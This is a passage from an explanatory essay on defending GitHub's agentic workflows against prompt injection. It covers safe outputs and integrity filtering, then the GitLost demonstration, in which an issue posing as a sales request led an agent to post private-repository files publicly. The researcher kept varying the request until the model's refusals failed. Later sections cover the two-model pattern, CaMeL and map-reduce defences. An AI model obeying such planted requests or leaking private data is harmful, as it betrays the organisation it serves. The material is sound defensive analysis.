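To change something, the agent submits a fixed-format request, which GitHub calls a safe output. A separate job checks the request against the maintainer's settings and carries it out with that job's own permissions. If a maintainer hasn't declared any safe outputs, the agent can open one issue per run. Maintainers can also use a trial mode to preview the agent's changes without applying them.

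Attaching files to new issues shows how carefully the product has to separate the two jobs. The agent names a file, and a program without special privileges reads it, but refuses to read from folders that normally hold credentials. The privileged job receives only the contents and never opens a location that the agent chose. If it did, an outsider might get the agent to name a file that only the privileged job could read, and the job would publish it.

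GitHub has also added two layers that don't depend on the form of the output. One is a separate job that scans proposed outputs for signs of an attack. The scan can miss attacks, but a mistake doesn't give the agent any new powers.

The other is integrity filtering, which limits what an agent sees. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, calls it the counterpart of safe outputs, which limit what the agent can send out. The filter uses an author's relationship to the project and whether anyone has vetted the item, so it can address a weakness of trigger gates, which is that a maintainer can still start an agent on a stranger's text. But an issue labeller has to read strangers' issues, so maintainers have to let that text through for the tasks in which the agent is most exposed.

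How well these measures protect a project depends on which outputs its maintainers allow. GitHub offers dozens of output types, and a few let the model make important decisions through simple requests. One lets the agent approve a workflow run that is waiting for a maintainer. Another assigns an issue to Copilot's coding agent, which passes the stranger's text to a second model that can write code. An experimental type merges pull requests once they meet the project's policies. Ordinary code can check every field in these requests, but the model still makes the decision.

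Organisations are using the product, though the evidence comes mainly from GitHub. Its June announcement of the public preview (GitHub, 2026) quoted James Hoare of Marks & Spencer, a British retailer, as saying that the company had built a catalogue of reusable workflows and that work which once took hours now took minutes. GitHub's *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows* describes how the ten-person team behind Aspire, a set of tools for building distributed applications, uses agents to turn merged code changes into proposed documentation, which experts then review. This use is relatively safe because maintainers have already accepted the code that the agent reads. Neither account measures how much useful work the restrictions prevent or how well the workflows resist attacks.

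Separation doesn't stop outsiders from running up a bill, so GitHub also limits spending. The default limits are $10 per run and $50 per day for each workflow, and GitHub skips the agent once a workflow has reached its daily limit. An outsider could therefore use up the daily limit and disable a public issue labeller for the rest of the day.

### GitLost

In July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security, an AI security company, published a demonstration that tested this design. Levi used a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

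Levi opened an issue in a public repository asking for the contents of files in other repositories, and wrote it to look like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched one file from a public repository and one from a private repository, then posted both in a public comment. Both were README files, which are seldom a project's most sensitive contents, but an agent with the same access could have read other files.

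Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma ran the test on its own repositories. The model refused some versions of the request, and Levi tried variations until one worked. The model's refusals had been part of GitHub's protection, and they failed as earlier tests of prompt injection would suggest.

The agent stayed within its limits on writing. The maintainer's settings allowed a comment, and the agent posted one on the issue that had started the workflow. It didn't need to steal a token, change a file or contact an unfamiliar server. A scan of the proposed comment could in principle have caught the leak, but only by detecting that an ordinary description of a software project came from a private repository.

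Accounts of GitLost differ on who was responsible. Noma calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights places more blame on a workflow with too many permissions. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* partly supports the second view. By default, an agent can read only its own repository and public ones, and a maintainer must supply an extra credential for it to read other private repositories. Someone who opens a workflow to the public and then adds that credential has made a serious mistake.

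GitHub's settings make the mistake easy, though. An option limits which repositories the agent may read, but if the maintainer leaves it out, the agent can read every repository the credential covers, so a maintainer who wants the agent to consult one private repository may expose all the others the credential covers. Setting the option to `current` restricts the agent to its own repository. It would be safer for GitHub to require a list of repositories whenever a maintainer supplies the extra credential.

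GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The Next Web reported in July that GitHub had not answered The Register's questions or added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. Kiteworks, in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, says that GitHub later updated its documentation, but that Noma thinks the underlying design flaw remains. Kiteworks sells data security products and doesn't describe the change, so this is weak evidence that GitHub fixed the problem. Cross (2026), in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, found no CVE and no reports of exploitation outside the demonstration.

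### Limiting what the agent can read

GitLost combined private data, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and it was already a known problem on GitHub. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* had described a similar attack in 2025 on a connector that let AI assistants use GitHub. A public issue could lead an assistant to reveal the names of its user's private repositories in a pull request. Willison did not know the best fix.

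GitHub's page about Agentic Workflows now uses the same idea and says that its six layers of defence "prevent agents from leaking private data", but it defines private data as secrets and credentials. The proxy can hide a token from the agent, but the agent still receives whatever files the token lets it fetch. Hiding the token therefore doesn't protect the contents of a private repository, which can be as valuable to an attacker as a credential.

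In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi attributes the flaw to a mismatch between where an agent's permissions apply and where its input comes from. The agent in the demonstration took requests from anyone on the internet but had the read access of someone inside the organisation. David C's rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person therefore has to cover reading as well as writing. If the agent can read only what the public can read, its comment may be false or embarrassing, but it can't reveal a private file.

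This rule prevents the agent from doing some useful work, such as checking a public bug report against private design notes. The project could instead have the agent write its answer in a private repository, where a person decides what to tell the public. The agent would then have to lose its access to public comments and outside websites. Its log would also have to be private, because outsiders can usually read the logs of a public repository's workflows. A secret or private file that appears in the log has leaked even if the second job rejects the agent's answer.

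SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma recommends limits of this kind, such as giving agents the fewest permissions they need and restricting what they can post publicly. Noma also advises cleaning up users' text before an agent reads it, but a filter strict enough to remove this politely worded request would probably remove many legitimate ones.

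### Designs that control the flow of data

Some researchers have tried to build separation into the agent itself, so that it can do more than choose from a list. In 2023, Willison proposed combining a privileged model, which has tools but receives only the user's instructions, with a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program runs both and stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as `$VAR1`. The privileged model can refer to an answer by its name but never receives the contents.

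To handle a GitHub issue, the privileged model might request a summary and then instruct the program to post `$VAR1` as a comment. The program replaces `$VAR1` with the summary only when posting the comment. This resembles the environment variable that keeps an issue's title out of a shell script. Text in the issue can't change which tools the privileged model uses, because that model never reads the text.

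The outsider still controls what `$VAR1` contains, so the comment could be false. If the quarantined model also extracted a file name or an address for a later step, the outsider could choose that too. Willison acknowledged that the pattern would make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, but did not measure either effect.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is meant to deal with the values as well. One model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each use of a tool, ordinary code checks those records against a policy. A policy for GitHub might allow public comments to contain only information from public sources. Under that policy, the interpreter would have stopped the comment in GitLost, regardless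 of how the issue was worded.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper about using the design in companies, explains how this differs from a sandbox. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker can put stolen data in an email that looks normal. CaMeL can reject that email because of where its contents came from. It works with an unmodified model because the checks happen outside the model. Like email in this example, the public comment in GitLost was a permitted channel.

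CaMeL's guarantee depends on how good its policies are and how accurately it records where values came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that the restricted form of Python used for CaMeL's programs inherits features that make it hard to prove in advance where data will go, and recommends a language designed for the purpose. Writing the policies may also be difficult in a project where the same agent answers questions, edits code and prepares releases.

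CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a modest loss for a much stronger guarantee, but the tasks were simulated office work, such as handling email and booking travel. Isbarov and colleagues also found that AgentDojo poorly predicted the results of live attacks on GitHub. CaMeL may be less suited to diagnosing a failed test than to office tasks, because an agent often has to read one log before it can decide what to look at next, and CaMeL sets its plan before reading anything.

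*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) states the principle common to such designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be "impossible" for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models, so it recommends building agents for narrower tasks.

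The paper's map-reduce pattern would have helped with Google's example workflow. A separate model run handles each piece of untrusted text and returns an answer in a restricted form, and a later step combines the answers. If each issue gets its own run, and the program tracks which answer belongs to which issue, text in one issue can't change the label on another. The project has to pay for more model runs. The pattern also doesn't suit a search for duplicates, because no run can compare two issues directly. The paper supports its patterns with case studies and does not measure how many tasks each one makes impossible.

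There seems to be no public account of a project using CaMeL or the full two-model pattern in GitHub Actions. Maintainers who want separation today will mostly have to use GitHub's product or divide the jobs themselves. That simpler arrangement is probably enough for a labeller. CaMeL is more useful for an agent that must combine private and public information, the case where GitHub's safe outputs give the least protection.

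### Wrong judgements that others trust

None of these designs can ensure that a model's judgement is correct. In the labelling example, an outsider could get the model to mark a report of a serious security flaw as a routine question. That is one of the 299 permitted results, so the check accepts it and the second job applies the label. If the maintainers read only issues marked as urgent, the report may go unread for months.

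The danger grows when a later job treats the model's answer as permission. GitHub lets an agent add a check result to a pull request, alongside the project's test results. A project might merge any pull request whose checks have all passed. The agent has no permission to merge anything, but its result helps determine what gets merged. The misled reviews in Isbarov and colleagues' tests would be especially harmful in such a project.

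Text can also gain trust as it moves through a project. A comment by the project's own bot may look more reliable than the stranger's issue it summarises, to people and to any later agent that judges text by its author. A filter that accepts the bot's comments could admit words it would have rejected from the stranger. Projects can avoid this by treating a model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the model read.

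Maintainers can also choose outputs that do less harm when they are wrong. Letting a model flag a report for attention is safer than letting it dismiss one. If an outsider tricks a labeller into marking spam as a possible security flaw, a maintainer wastes a few minutes and finds the mistake. But when a real flaw is marked as spam, the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody reads the report. A project could let the model add the security label but leave the spam label to a person.

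Checking a sample of the model's decisions helps find ordinary errors but is a poor defence against a targeted attack. A maintainer who rereads one in 20 of the issues marked as spam has a 5% chance of catching a single manipulated one.
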